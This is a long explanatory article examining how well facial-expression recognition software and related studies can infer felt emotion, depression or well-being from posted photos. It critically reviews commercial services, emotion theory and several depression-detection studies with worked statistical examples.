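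Label shift can raise accuracy as well as lower it. On the film stills, Azure correctly labelled 85 per cent of the happy faces and 94 per cent of the neutral ones, but an average of 31 per cent for the other five emotions. If an album of 1,000 faces had 600 happy, 300 neutral and 20 of each other emotion, Azure would get 510 + 282 + 31 = 823 of them right at the same error rates. Its accuracy would rise from 57 to 82 per cent, although it would still mislabel most of the other 100 faces.

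If the new mix is known, there is a simple correction. Let $p_k$ be the model's output for label k, $r_k$ that label's share of the training pictures and $q_k$ its share of the album. The corrected output is

$$p'_k = \frac{p_k \, q_k / r_k}{p_1 q_1 / r_1 + p_2 q_2 / r_2 + \dots + p_K q_K / r_K}$$

Suppose a model trained on equal numbers of each expression gives a laughing, open-mouthed face 0.60 for surprise and 0.40 for happiness. If 60 per cent of the faces in the album are happy and 5 per cent are surprised, adjusting for that mix changes the outputs to 0.11 for surprise and 0.89 for happiness. This correction requires calibrated outputs and a measurement of the album's mix of expressions. It also makes the software less likely to report rare expressions, which is a drawback for anyone looking for the one sad face among the smiles.

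### 2,234 Facebook profile pictures

In *Dataset on individual differences in self-reported personality and inferred emotional expression*, Marengo, Settanni and Montag (2022) ran two commercial services, Microsoft's Azure Face and Face++, on pictures that ordinary people had chosen for their own profiles. They recruited 2,234 Italian Facebook users between March and June 2018, who filled in a personality questionnaire and agreed to share their profile data. The researchers downloaded each person's current profile picture at 200 by 200 pixels.

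Most of the pictures were unusable for the comparison. At least one service found no face in 861 of them, and at least one found several faces in another 645. That left 728 pictures, or 33 per cent, in which both services found exactly one face. Not all of the 861 were software errors, since some people use a sunset or a cat as their profile picture. The published data do not show how many of the 861 contained a face.

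For the remaining 728 pictures, the researchers calculated Spearman correlations, which compare how each service's scores for an emotion rank the pictures. A value of 1 means the two rankings are identical, and 0 means they are unrelated.

| Expression | Mean score, Microsoft | Mean score, Face++ | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Happiness | 0.5859 | 0.5181 | .85 |
| Neutral | 0.3879 | 0.3103 | .81 |
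| Sadness | 0.0065 | 0.0488 | .36 |
| Surprise | 0.0080 | 0.0542 | .33 |
| Anger | 0.0015 | 0.0223 | .23 |
| Fear | 0.0011 | 0.0251 | .20 |
| Disgust | 0.0004 | 0.0213 | .16 |

The services agreed well about happiness and neutrality, but this is largely a single result, because in effect they agreed about who was smiling. Nearly all of Microsoft's total score goes to one or the other, so a picture that scores lower on happiness scores higher on neutrality. Microsoft's happiness scores had a correlation of -.80 with Face++'s neutral scores.

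Face++ and Microsoft agreed much less about everything else. Face++'s anger scores correlated more strongly with Microsoft's neutral scores (.32) than with its anger scores (.23). Microsoft's sadness scores correlated more strongly with Face++'s neutral scores (.49) than with its sadness scores (.36), and correlated negatively with Face++'s happiness scores (-.60). Microsoft may often have given high sadness scores to people who simply weren't smiling.

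This is a reason to be cautious about research that treats sadness scores from personal photos as measurements. *Mapping perceived sentiments in university campuses with varied landscape metrics*, for example, describes a study of photos from volunteers recruited through the Chinese platform Weibo. The researchers cropped and rotated the photos to help the software, scored them only as happy, sad or neutral, and subtracted the sad score from the happy one. They used a different program from Microsoft's, so its sadness scores may be better. But sad faces are still hard to tell from neutral ones, even with only three labels.

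Some of the correlations may be low because hardly anyone looks angry in a profile picture. Microsoft's average anger score was 0.0015, so ranking the 728 pictures by anger mostly means ranking tiny numbers, and small quirks in either program can change the order. The two services might agree well on a collection with many angry faces, but the rankings are of little use for profile pictures.

Agreement between services is limited evidence of accuracy. No person labelled the expressions in these pictures, so the correlations can't show how often either service was right. Both may have learned from similar web pictures with similar labels, which could lead them to make the same mistakes. A correlation also doesn't measure whether the scores are the same size. If one service gave every picture half the happiness score that the other did, the correlation would still be 1. Agreement about a smile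 also doesn't show how the person felt.

Disagreement between two services is more informative about their accuracy than agreement is. If they label 30 pictures out of 100 differently, at most one of them can be right about each of those 30, so their average accuracy can't be higher than 85 per cent. They may be right about all of the 70 they agree on, or about none.

### What has improved since

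Jung and colleagues published in 2017, Marengo and colleagues collected their pictures in 2018, and Küntzler and colleagues published in 2021, so all three studies tested earlier systems. Microsoft withdrew its emotion scores on 21 June 2022, so nobody can repeat the Azure tests with the current service. By then, some products already found nearly all faces. Face++ missed only 0.5 per cent of the film stills, and Rekognition missed no more than 3.7 per cent of any collection in the tests by Suresh and colleagues.

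Expression models have become more accurate on unfamiliar pictures, partly because they train on more data. Suresh and colleagues list cross-dataset results on RAF-DB of 39.0 to 53.1 per cent from papers published between 2017 and 2019, compared with 72 to 80 per cent in the table above. In their own experiments, training on ten times as many pictures raised accuracy on an unfamiliar collection by about ten points. Large general models may also help. *MotivNet* (2025) builds on Sapiens, a large vision model from Meta, and performs about as well as models designed to work across datasets, without special training for that purpose.

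Another approach, domain adaptation, adjusts a model using unlabelled pictures from the new source. In one common version, a second network learns to identify which collection a face came from, much like Li and Deng's classifier. The expression model then learns features that the second network cannot use to identify the collection, in the hope that they describe only the expression. AGRA, a method of this type, raised the ResNet-50's average accuracy on five unfamiliar collections from 58.79 to 66.13 per cent.

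Most of that gain came from laboratory pictures. The score rose by 14 points on CK+ and 11 on JAFFE, but by only 4.5 on FER-2013 and 1 on ExpW, which both contain pictures from the web. These web pictures are more like posted photos, but they are also more like the RAF-DB pictures the model had trained on, which may have left less for adaptation to fix.

Turnbull and colleagues tested eight methods that adapt a model while it is in use, a few pictures at a time. One of them, TENT, adjusts the network to make its predictions more confident, which only helps when most of the predictions are already right. It raised the AffectNet-trained model's score on RAF-DB from 72.2 to 74.8 per cent, but lowered a FER+-trained model's score on AffectNet from 41.8 to 39.7 per cent.

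One method, SHOT, produced the largest gain and some of the largest losses. It raised the FER+-trained model's score on AffectNet by more than 11 points, to 53.2 per cent, but lowered the same model's score on RAF-DB from 81.0 to 67.1. It also cut the RAF-DB score of a model that had trained on RAF-DB and needed no adaptation, from 92.9 to 69.7. Turnbull and colleagues think SHOT works best on collections with unreliable labels, such as AffectNet.

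The mix of emotions may be a better explanation. SHOT rewards a model for spreading its predictions evenly across the labels. This helps on AffectNet's balanced test set, but happy and neutral faces dominate RAF-DB and FER+. In an album full of smiles, SHOT would probably relabel some as fear or disgust, and without human labels, whoever ran the software would have no accuracy score to reveal the mistake.

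## Does the expression in a posted photo show what the person felt?

An expression model that labelled perceived emotion perfectly could still be wrong about whether the person in a photo was happy. How often it would be wrong depends on how closely people's expressions match their feelings. Tcherkassof and Dupré (2020), in *The emotion–facial expression link*, note that the makers of several expression-recognition tools assumed that the two match closely, although psychologists still dispute this.

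According to the basic emotion view, which comes from Ekman's work, each of a handful of emotions has its own typical set of facial movements. An angry person lowers the brows and presses the lips together, perhaps with a movement added or missing, and anyone who knows the pattern can usually recognize the anger. When the face doesn't match the feeling, on this view, something has interfered, such as a display rule (a social norm about when to show an emotion).

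Constructivists, most famously the psychologist Lisa Feldman Barrett, think the word "anger" covers many different episodes. People move their faces differently in these episodes because the situations require different responses. Someone might scowl at a jammed door and smile at an infuriating boss, and on this view the smile is as much a part of the anger as the scowl.

### Four tests for reading a feeling from a face

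In *Emotional Expressions Reconsidered*, Barrett, Adolphs and colleagues (2019) review the evidence for Ekman's six emotions. They criticise the habit of treating one posed face, such as a scowl, as the expression of an emotion, and cite some of their own early experiments as examples.

Inferring happiness from a smile is called a reverse inference. It requires the probability that a smiling person is happy, or P(happy | smile). Most experiments measure the probability that a happy person smiles, or P(smile | happy), because researchers try to make people happy and then count the smiles. These two probabilities can be very different, just as nearly all professional basketball players are tall but very few tall people play professional basketball.

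Barrett and colleagues set four tests that a facial expression must pass before anyone can use it to infer an emotion:

1. Reliability: people who feel the emotion usually make the face.
2. Specificity: people who don't feel it usually don't make the face.
3. Generalisability: both patterns hold across studies, situations and populations.
4. Validity: independent evidence confirms that the people in the studies really were in that emotional state.

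For reliability and specificity, they count rates of 70 to 90 per cent as strong support, 40 to 69 per cent as moderate and 20 to 39 per cent as weak. These are their ratings for adults in the United States and other developed countries:

| What researchers studied | Reliability | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| Spontaneous faces in the laboratory | Weak | Unknown |
| Spontaneous faces in everyday settings | Weak | Unknown |
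| Faces posed on request | Weak to strong | Unknown |
| Observers choosing an emotion word from a list | Moderate to strong | Unknown |
| Observers using their own words | Weak to moderate | Weak |

The last two rows concern perceived emotion. Observers agree more when they choose from a short list, partly because the list leaves out other answers. In experiments that offered different options, people called scowling faces "determined" or "puzzled". Most benchmarks for expression models also use short lists.

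The first two rows matter most for felt emotion, but researchers have studied how people read facial expressions more than how people produce them. *From seeing to showing* suggests that the long dominance of basic emotion theory may be one reason.

The best summary of the evidence is *Do Emotions Result in their Predicted Facial Expressions?* (Durán and Fernández-Dols, 2021), which combined the results of many studies. In a typical study, researchers show volunteers something meant to cause an emotion, ask them what they feel and code their facial movements. On average, the full predicted expression accompanied the emotion 13 per cent of the time. Including partial expressions raised the figure to 23 per cent. The intensity of the reported emotion correlated with the intensity of the predicted expression at .30 on average. The link was strongest for disgust and weakest for surprise. Barrett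 and colleagues used an earlier version of this analysis, which covered 4,487 participants and gave similar averages.

**Specificity.** Most studies don't report how often people make a face without feeling the matching emotion, so specificity is largely unknown. But some expressions clearly lack it, such as the Duchenne smile, the combination of raised cheeks and pulled-up lip corners in the holiday photo. People can produce this smile deliberately when they aren't happy, and they often use it to signal friendliness or submission, although many people regard it as the sign of real happiness.

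Studies outside the laboratory have produced similarly weak results, and other researchers often fail to replicate the stronger ones. Barrett and colleagues describe two studies of judo fighters who had just won a match. Only 8 of 55 winners in the first study and 25 of 119 in the second produced a Duchenne smile, and all eight in the first did so while interacting with someone. Interacting with an audience predicted these smiles better than the fighters' reported happiness did. Barrett and colleagues found no study that measured spontaneous expressions during emotional events among people in small, remote societies.

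Researchers almost never test whether the expression in a posted photo shows what the person felt, and it is hard to see how they could do so properly, because no bodily measurement reliably identifies an emotion. When people are angry, for example, the electrical conductance of their skin can rise, fall or stay the same. Researchers therefore compare the face with somebody's judgement, either volunteers' reports of how they feel or the researchers' own assumption that something such as a snake causes fear.

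This problem also weakens the case against reading feelings from faces. If people describe their feelings badly, the measured link between face and feeling will be weak even if their faces follow their feelings closely. In *Facial Expressions and Self-Reported Emotions When Viewing Nature Images* (Franěk, Petružálek and Šefara, 2022), 51 students viewed 20 landscapes while commercial software scored their faces. The students reported clearly different feelings about attractive and unattractive scenes, but their faces barely moved and the software found no difference. The researchers suspect that the students were repeating conventional ideas about beautiful scenery. The students may also have enjoyed the scenery, but too mildly for it to show on their faces as they looked at a screen. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations.

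### The case for a link

*Emotions do reliably co-occur with predicted facial signals* (2023), a reply to Durán and Fernández-Dols, draws the opposite conclusion from the same data. It points out that the link between emotion and expression is up to 50 per cent stronger than a typical finding in social psychology, and stronger than 76 per cent of the results of earlier meta-analyses in social and personality psychology. It also objects that the main analysis of happiness left out studies of amusement and studies that followed changes within the same person. It argues that including them would have made the link stronger.

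Both sides can be right about the numbers because they are answering different questions. A correlation of .30 is reasonable evidence that feelings and facial expressions are connected. But it means that only 9 per cent (.30 squared) of the variation in one goes with variation in the other, which is too little to tell what one person felt in one photo.

An expression with low reliability can still be useful evidence. Suppose people make the full fear face in 13 per cent of frightening moments and 1 per cent of all other moments. Most frightened people wouldn't make it, but someone who did would be much more likely to be afraid than someone who didn't, because the face is 13 times as common in frightening moments as in others. Barrett and colleagues are right that the published evidence doesn't justify reading emotions from faces. But few studies report how often people make an expression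 when they don't feel the emotion, so the evidence doesn't show that every expression is a poor guide either.

Dacher Keltner and colleagues, who work in Ekman's tradition, have moved beyond six emotions and propose more than 20 distinct expressions, which can involve the voice and body as well as the face. Alan Cowen, Keltner and others used software to analyse a very large collection of online videos from many countries, and found that particular expressions tend to occur in similar contexts in different parts of the world. This is good evidence that expressions carry information about what is going on around a person, but weaker evidence about what the person feels, since the researchers didn't ask the people in the videos how they felt.

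Other researchers no longer expect every emotion to have its own facial expression. According to *A multi-level framework for the functions of emotions and their expressions*, whether humans evolved to display an emotion depended on the costs and benefits of letting others see it. Fear, joy and disgust have facial expressions, while jealousy, envy and regret don't appear to have distinctive ones. If that is correct, no model could detect from her expression that the woman on the beach regretted coming.

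The two sides partly agree. Barrett and colleagues accept that people smile when happy and scowl when angry more often than chance would predict. They also quote Keltner and a co-author, who deny that there is a "one-to-one correspondence" between facial movements and emotions. Smiles may be more reliable than the average expression, at least for some feelings. Research that Franěk and colleagues summarise found a close link between smiling and amusement, but only a low to moderate one between smiling and other positive emotions. A smile in a photo may therefore be better evidence that someone was amused by a joke than that they enjoyed looking at the sea.

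Both sides also expect people to smile for a camera when they don't feel like it. Ekman's followers would explain the smile by a display rule, and constructivists would explain it by the situation. For a posted photo, the fact that the person was posing matters much more than which theory is right.

### Smiling for an audience

People usually come closer to the textbook expression of an emotion when researchers ask them to pose it than when they feel it. Barrett and colleagues warn that these poses may only show what people believe the emotion looks like. People are also posing when they smile because a friend taking their photo asked them to.

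Children learn early to smile when they are disappointed. In an experiment by the psychologist Pamela Cole, preschool children expected a reward but received a disappointing present, such as broken sunglasses. When the unfamiliar adult who gave it to them smiled, they smiled back with raised cheeks and said thank you. Many also looked down, slumped their shoulders and made negative comments about the present. An expression model that cropped a photo of the scene to the child's face would miss the slumped shoulders.

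Selfies give people even more control. Diefenbach and Christoforakos (2017), in *The Selfie Paradox*, point out that people can use the phone's screen as a mirror to adjust their faces before they take the picture, and can choose and edit the result afterwards. They often have an audience in mind from the start. People also have to stop what they are doing to take a selfie. If the woman on the beach gets out of the sea to take one, her expression may reflect how she feels about having her picture taken more than how she felt during the swim.

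The smile may still be genuine. Diefenbach and Christoforakos surveyed 238 people in Germany, Austria and Switzerland and found that those who habitually promote their strengths, or disclose their feelings to win sympathy, felt especially positive while taking selfies. The participants also considered their own selfies more authentic than other people's, which can't be true of everyone. Someone might also post a tearful picture partly to get sympathy.

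Elahimanesh, Mohammadkhani and Kasaei (2025), in *Emotion Alignment*, tried to measure the gap between the emotions in people's posts and their emotions in real life. For each of 105 Persian-speaking users of X, they collected 50 recent tweets, 20 recent images and the profile picture. They then asked 393 of the users' friends, relatives and partners to rate how happy, sad, angry and so on each user had recently been, on a scale from 1 to 10. One program scored the faces in the images and another scored the tweets.

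| Category | Friends' ratings | Faces in images | Tweets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Happiness | 24.4% | 48.4% | 16.8% |
| Sadness | 18.1% | 8.4% | 22.7% |
| Neutral | 20.1% | 3.9% | 24.4% |
| Anger | 13.7% | 4.5% | 15.8% |
| Intense emotions, such as love or surprise | 22.8% | 34.8% | 20.5% |

Researchers report that users' images were 28.67 per cent similar to the users' real-life emotions, compared with 75.88 per cent for their tweets. People plausibly look happier in their pictures than they seem to their friends, but the size of the gap is much less certain.

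The researchers calculated the 28.67 per cent figure by adding up the differences between the five percentages and subtracting the total from 100, so it is not the share of pictures that matched. This is a harsh way to score similarity. On average, the profiles for the images and for real life overlap by about 64 per cent.

The friends' ratings are also skewed towards an even mix of emotions. The researchers turned each set of five ratings into percentages, so a user rated 10 for happiness and the minimum of 1 for the other four emotions would come out as only 71 per cent happy. The program that scored the faces could give a single emotion a higher percentage than that.

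The program may be the biggest problem. It was trained on FER-2013, and surprise is the only one of that collection's seven labels that fits "intense emotions", so the program apparently gave surprise more than a third of its total score. The two commercial services that Marengo and colleagues tested on Italian profile pictures gave surprise about 1 and 5 per cent. Persian-speaking X users are unlikely to look that much more surprised than Italian Facebook users, so much of the difference is probably software error. The friends were also thinking of love and nostalgia, which FER-2013 has no labels for.

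Even with a better program, the comparison wouldn't show what anyone felt in a particular picture, because the friends reported the emotions they had perceived over a recent period. Nobody asked the users how they felt when they took each photo.

### What the crop and the still frame leave out

Expression models usually analyse only the face, but people also use what surrounds it. In *Professional actors demonstrate variability, not stereotypical expressions, when portraying emotional states*, raters judged photographs of actors who had posed in response to detailed scenarios, and their judgements varied depending on whether they saw the face alone or with its scenario. Even the professional actors portrayed only three of 13 kinds of emotion (fear, happiness and surprise) with moderate reliability and specificity.

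Context may matter most when emotions are strongest. Hillel Aviezer and colleagues showed people pictures of professional tennis players who had just won or lost an important point. Viewers who saw only the faces couldn't reliably tell the winners from the losers, but those who saw only the bodies could. A photo cropped tightly to the face might therefore make intense joy look like agony.

Context doesn't always change which emotion people see in a face. Barrett and colleagues describe an experiment that combined faces with bodies in mismatched situations, such as a scowling face on a body holding a soiled nappy. Children looked back and forth between the face and the body before deciding on an emotion. Adults looked mainly at the face, and the body didn't affect their answers.

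A still photo also leaves out movement. Straulino, Scarpazza and Sartori (2023), in *What is missing in the study of emotion expression?*, stress that the face is never static and that the rest of the body takes part in an expression. Scherer, Ellgring and colleagues (2019), in *Dynamic Facial Expression of Emotion and Observer Inference*, use a theory in which people evaluate an event in several ways, and each evaluation produces its own facial movements. For example, if somebody calls the woman's name, she might raise her eyebrows at the sudden noise and then smile when she recognises a friend. A photo taken in between could show raised eyebrows and half a smile, which an expression model might label as fear or surprise.

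A video would show the order of these movements. It would also help an observer judge whether she was smiling only for the picture, by showing how quickly the smile appeared and whether it vanished as soon as her friend lowered the phone.

### How much evidence is a smile?

A smile can be evidence of happiness without being good evidence. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability, makes the difference clear. In its odds form, with "unhappy" meaning anything other than happy, it is

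$$\frac{P(\text{happy} \mid \text{smile})}{P(\text{unhappy} \mid \text{smile})} = \frac{P(\text{happy})}{P(\text{unhappy})} \times \frac{P(\text{smile} \mid \text{happy})}{P(\text{smile} \mid \text{unhappy})}$$

The first fraction on the right is the odds that the person is happy before anyone looks at her face. The second is the likelihood ratio, which measures how much the smile should change those odds.

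Suppose, purely for illustration, that people smile in 90 per cent of their posted photos when they are happy and in 80 per cent when they are unhappy. The likelihood ratio is 0.90 / 0.80, so a smile multiplies the odds of happiness by only 1.125. If 70 per cent of people in holiday photos are happy, the odds before looking are 70 to 30, or 2.33. The woman's smile raises them to 2.63, a probability of 72.4 per cent, so looking at her face has added only 2.4 percentage points.

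A missing smile would be more informative. Its likelihood ratio is 0.10 / 0.20, which halves the odds and lowers the probability that she is happy to 54 per cent.

More accurate software would barely improve the inference. Suppose a program detects 95 per cent of smiles and wrongly reports one on 5 per cent of unsmiling faces. It would report smiles for 86 per cent of the happy people and 77 per cent of the unhappy ones, which gives a likelihood ratio of 1.117. A perfect program would raise the ratio to 1.125 and change the final probability by about a tenth of a percentage point.

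Choosing the best shot is one way for the ratio to get so low. Suppose that in any single candid shot, people smile 30 per cent of the time when they are happy and 15 per cent when they are not. One random shot with a smile would then double the odds of happiness. But if someone takes twelve shots and posts a smiling one whenever there is one, the chance that the posted photo shows a smile is

$$1 - (1 - s)^{12}$$

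where s is the chance of a smile in each shot. That comes to 98.6 per cent for happy people and 85.8 per cent for unhappy people, and the likelihood ratio drops from 2 to 1.15. The formula treats the shots as independent. Shots taken seconds apart tend to look alike, so the real drop would be smaller, but asking everyone to smile would lower the ratio further.

The setting of a photo can be a far better guide to what someone felt than their face. If 90 per cent of wedding guests are happy, a smile raises the chance that a guest is happy to just 91 per cent. If only 30 per cent of people in a hospital waiting room are happy, a smile there raises the chance to just 33 per cent.

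Ten smiling photos of the same woman would not multiply the odds by 1.125 ten times either, because she may smile whenever she sees a camera. Whether many photos together can reveal something more lasting, such as depression, is a separate question. To find the true likelihood ratio for a single photo, researchers would have to ask people how they felt each time someone photographed them, and then check which photos they posted.

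## Can many photos together reveal depression or well-being?

The woman on the beach may have 300 other pictures on her account. Someone looking for signs of depression can check whether the whole collection differs from that of a person who is well, without knowing how she felt in any one picture.

*MoodCam* (Islam, Zhang and Bae, 2024) describes an emotion as a brief, intense reaction to something specific, and a mood as a weaker background feeling that can last for hours or days. Depression lasts for weeks or longer and involves more than sadness, with symptoms such as poor sleep, tiredness and loss of interest. A depressed person can still laugh at a joke, and crying at a funeral doesn't mean someone is depressed. Life satisfaction, a common measure of well-being, is someone's judgement of their life as a whole.

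Even a program that could read felt emotion perfectly from every photo would still have to infer a lasting state, such as depression or well-being, from a series of emotions. With posted photos, it must first infer those emotions from the expressions people displayed at moments they chose to photograph and publish.

### What averaging can and can't fix

Suppose a program gives each of the woman's photos a happiness score from 0 to 100, and that her score in photo i is

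$$x_i = s + b + e_i$$

Here s is the score that her lasting state would produce if she ignored the camera, and b is what she adds by habit because she smiles for photos. The last term, e_i, covers everything that varies from one picture to the next, such as a joke, a blink or a software error. If these variations are independent, with an average of zero and a standard deviation of σ, the typical error in the average of n photos is

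$$\sqrt{b^2 + \frac{\sigma^2}{n}}$$

If the random error in each photo (σ) is 20 points and a habit of smiling for photos raises the score by 30, the typical error is 36 points for one photo, 30.3 for 25 photos and 30.1 for 100. Averaging removes nearly all the random error, which makes the score very stable and may make it look trustworthy, but the habit still makes it 30 points too high.

If everybody had the same habit, it wouldn't affect comparisons between people. But some people beam at every camera and others never do. Let V_s be how much people's lasting states vary, V_b how much their habits vary and V_e the random variation between photos. If the three are unrelated, the correlation between people's average scores and their lasting states is

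$$r = \sqrt{\frac{V_s}{V_s + V_b + V_e / n}}$$

With invented values of 1, 9 and 30, the correlation is .16 for one photo, .28 for ten and .31 for 100. It cannot exceed .32, however many photos people post.

One way around this problem is to compare people only with themselves. In *Smartphone monitoring of smiling as a behavioral proxy of well-being in everyday life*, Poh, Liao and colleagues (2025) at Google analyzed 405,448 video clips of 233 American adults. For a week, participants' phones recorded eight-second clips through the front camera after participants unlocked the screen, and a program scored the smiles. Some people smiled much more than others on average, so the researchers subtracted each person's average from their scores. Smiling was lowest on Mondays and highest on Sundays, and the pattern across the week correlated at .92 with happiness in a national poll.

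That correlation is very high, but it is based on only seven data points, one for each day of the week, and each is an average over many people. The poll surveyed people other than the participants, so the result doesn't show that participants who smiled more were happier. Subtracting each person's average removes the habit, but it also removes any information about who is happier overall.

The same correction is harder to apply to posted photos. The woman's habit may change if she gets a job that requires a cheerful profile picture or meets a partner who takes better photos. If she stops posting when she feels low, there will be no photos from those months to average.

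### Colours and likes on Instagram

One well-known study of depression in posted photos used almost no information from faces. In *Instagram photos reveal predictive markers of depression*, Reece and Danforth (2017) recruited 166 Instagram users through an online marketplace for small jobs and downloaded all 43,950 of their posted photos. Of these users, 71 had a history of depression. The researchers used software to measure each photo's average hue, saturation and brightness, and to check whether the user had applied an Instagram filter. They also counted likes, comments and posts per day. They counted the faces in each photo but did not use a model to read their expressions.

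Photos from the depressed users tended to be bluer, greyer and darker than other users' photos, and to get more comments and fewer likes. They were more likely to include a face, but had fewer faces on average. Depressed users applied filters less often, and when they did, they favoured Inkwell, which makes a photo black and white.

Other online workers rated 13,184 of the photos for how happy, sad, likable and interesting they seemed. On average, they rated the depressed users' photos as sadder and less happy. These ratings predicted depression less well than the software's measurements did. The ratings, including those for sadness, were almost unrelated to how blue, dark or grey a photo was.

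The table compares the predictions with a benchmark that Reece and Danforth took from earlier research on how well general practitioners recognise depression without a questionnaire. Specificity is the share of healthy cases that the model or doctor correctly identified as not depressed.

| | All photos | Only photos from before the diagnosis | General practitioners |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recall | 70% | 32% | 51% |
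| Specificity | 48% | 83% | 81% |
| Precision | 60% | 54% | 42% |

The model's accuracy was 60 per cent, although *MF-GCN* (2025), a paper on detecting depression from eye movements, faces and voices, cites the 70 per cent as its accuracy. Reece and Danforth report that in every 100 cases, their model correctly identified 37 as depressed, missed 17 and raised 23 false alarms. The other 23 were healthy cases that it correctly cleared, so it was right 60 times. A program that always answered "depressed" would have been right 54 times.

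Reece and Danforth also conclude that their model improved considerably on the doctors, partly because most of the cases it labelled depressed were depressed. But that share, known as precision, depends on how common depression is in the data. Depression accounted for about 54 per cent of cases in the Instagram data and 21.9 per cent of the doctors' patients. With the same error rates and the doctors' mix of patients, the model's precision would fall to about 27 per cent, well below the doctors' 42 per cent. It would still find more of the depressed patients than the doctors did, but it would also raise far more false alarms.

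The second column shows results for a model trained only on photos from before the diagnosis, to check whether people post differently only after they know they are depressed. Someone with a diagnosis may choose gloomy pictures to express it. The model found about a third of the depressed cases. The researchers think this understates what is possible, because the model had less data to learn from.

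Each "case" in these figures is everything one user posted on one day. The study had 24,713 of these cases from 166 users, or about 149 each. The researchers argued that a single photo contains too little information, and that treating a whole posting history as one unit would be wrong because a person with depression isn't depressed at every moment. Guntuku, Preotiuc-Pietro and colleagues (2019), in *What Twitter Profile and Posted Images Reveal About Depression and Anxiety*, object that the study measured depression only once per person. Every day in a user's history therefore has the same label, however the user felt that day.

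The days of one user resemble each other, so 24,713 days provide much less evidence than 24,713 separate people would. A few people who often use the Inkwell filter could produce a big difference in filter use between the groups. If a user's days appear in both the training and test data, a model can also learn to recognise that user's style and repeat the label it saw in training.

The study also included only people who were willing to share their Instagram data. Of the 509 people who began the survey, 221 (43 per cent) refused, even after the researchers gave them several privacy guarantees. Nobody knows whether their photos would have shown the same patterns. Reece and Danforth describe their findings as promising leads rather than enduring facts.

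### Faces in Twitter profile pictures

Guntuku and colleagues did score expressions and studied far more people. Their results are easy to overstate because they used three groups of users and measured depression in two ways.

| Group | Users | Source of the depression scores | Pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 28,749 | Questionnaire | No |
| Large Twitter group | 4,132 | Inferred from tweets | Yes |
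| Small Twitter group | 887 | Questionnaire | Yes |

The researchers trained a program on the Facebook group to predict questionnaire scores from the words in people's status updates. Its predictions correlated with the real scores at .32. They then ran the program on the large Twitter group's tweets and treated its output as those users' depression scores.

Two commercial services scored the faces in this group's profile pictures. Users with higher depression scores smiled less (a correlation of -.185) and looked more neutral (.149). They looked only slightly angrier (.082), and there was no significant link with fear or disgust. The researchers suggest that people avoid showing negative emotions online, so depression shows up as less cheerfulness. Anxious users smiled slightly more (.074), perhaps to keep up appearances.

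Together, the expression features predicted depression scores at r = .17 for users the model hadn't trained on. The age, gender and race that software estimated from the same pictures predicted the scores better, at r = .25, and all the features combined reached r = .31.

A correlation of .17 accounts for only about 3 per cent of the variance (.17 squared is .029). Suppose someone compares two random users and guesses that the one whose profile picture the model rates as gloomier has the higher depression score. If the scores follow a bell curve, the guess will be right about 55 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent by chance.

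Even this predicts only the score the text program would give someone's tweets. In the small group of Twitter users who had filled in a questionnaire, those scores correlated with surveyed depression at only .12. If faces were related to depression only through whatever the text program detects, their correlation with surveyed depression would be about .17 × .12, or .02. The true correlation could be higher, but the study predicted surveyed depression only from posted images, so it did not test the expressions in profile pictures.

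Posted images allow a direct comparison. In the large group, the best model of their colours, composition and content predicted the text-based depression scores at r = .619. In the small group, the best model predicted surveyed depression at r = .167. The smaller sample may explain some of the drop, since only 560 of the surveyed users had posted at least 20 images. But the large group's images and tweets came from the same accounts, and both probably reflect traits such as age and hobbies. That would make the text-based scores easier to predict than depression itself.

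No single image feature had a statistically significant link to depression measured by survey after a correction for multiple comparisons. Researchers make this correction because testing dozens of features will produce a few apparent links by chance. Guntuku and colleagues take the result as a sign that such research needs larger samples.

The text-based scores do contain some information about depression. A model trained on them in the large group predicted surveyed depression in the small group at r = .164, almost as well as the best model trained on questionnaires. But neither kind of model was accurate enough to reveal much about an individual.

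### Photos that nobody posed for

Phones can also photograph people who aren't posing. *MoodCapture* (Nepal, Pillai and colleagues, 2024) studied 177 Americans with a clinical diagnosis of major depression. Three times a day for 90 days, an app asked them eight questions about their symptoms. While they answered the one about feeling "down, depressed, or hopeless", the app took up to five pictures through the front camera. They had agreed to this, but a small green dot was the only sign that the camera was on. The study collected about 125,000 pictures.

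Dartmouth's announcement, *Phone App Uses AI to Detect Depression From Facial Cues* (2024), gives the app's accuracy as 75 per cent. But in the paper's results tables, the two best models had an average recall, or balanced accuracy, of only 0.60 and 0.61. Guessing would give 0.50, and a model given only the person's age, gender and time spent on the survey got 0.52. About 67 per cent of the pictures in the analysis were labelled "depressed", so a program that always gave that answer would have been 67 per cent accurate, and even 75 per cent would be a modest gain over it.

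The announcement also describes an app that detects the onset of depression "before the user even knows something is wrong". The study couldn't have shown this, because every participant already had a diagnosis and the correct answers were the participants' own reports of how they felt. The models were used to distinguish depressed people's worse moments from their better ones, and the study included no healthy people for comparison.

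The three-dimensional positions of points on the face were more useful than expressions. They produced the 0.60, while a model that used only action units, the coded facial movements, reached 0.54. Many of the most important points were on one side of the face, which the researchers link to the way people hold their phones, often leaving part of the face out of the picture.

Dartmouth's *In the Face of Depression* (2025), a later profile of Andrew Campbell, who works on the app, reports that its accuracy has risen to "around 80 percent". Campbell says it probably needs to reach 90 or 95 per cent before anyone should tell a user they seem to be at risk.

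Smaller studies have produced similar results. Islam and colleagues collected facial data from 25 people during 15,995 phone interactions and tried to predict whether their mood was pleasant or unpleasant, and calm or excited. They tested each model on a person it hadn't been trained on. The models' AUC ranged from 0.58 to 0.64. AUC is the chance that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

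*FacePsy* (Islam and Bae, 2024) looked for depressive episodes, also in 25 people. The model's AUC was 0.67 for people it had not been trained on and 0.81 when it had been trained on the same person's other days. Steady differences between people could explain the gap, because data on how someone usually looks makes a change easier to detect. A less encouraging possibility is that some participants were depressed on most days, so recognising the person was nearly enough to get the answer right.

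The strongest result comes from video. In *Do Depressive Facial Patterns Transfer Across Cultures and Contexts?*, Sadeghi, Richer and colleagues (2026) used recordings of 256 people in Germany, half of whom had a depressive disorder confirmed by a structured clinical interview, and a collection of 275 interviews in English. A model trained on one collection reached an AUC of 0.70 when classifying people in the other, despite the change of language and setting. Models that estimated the severity of depression transferred best when trained on footage of people passively watching a screen. The researchers think deliberate changes of expression can mask the subtle slowing of movement that goes with depression.

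That is one reason to doubt that these methods would work on an Instagram account, where many of the expressions are deliberate. A still photo also lacks much of what Sadeghi and colleagues measured, such as how quickly the face moves and how much the head turns. None of these four studies tested its models on posted photos.

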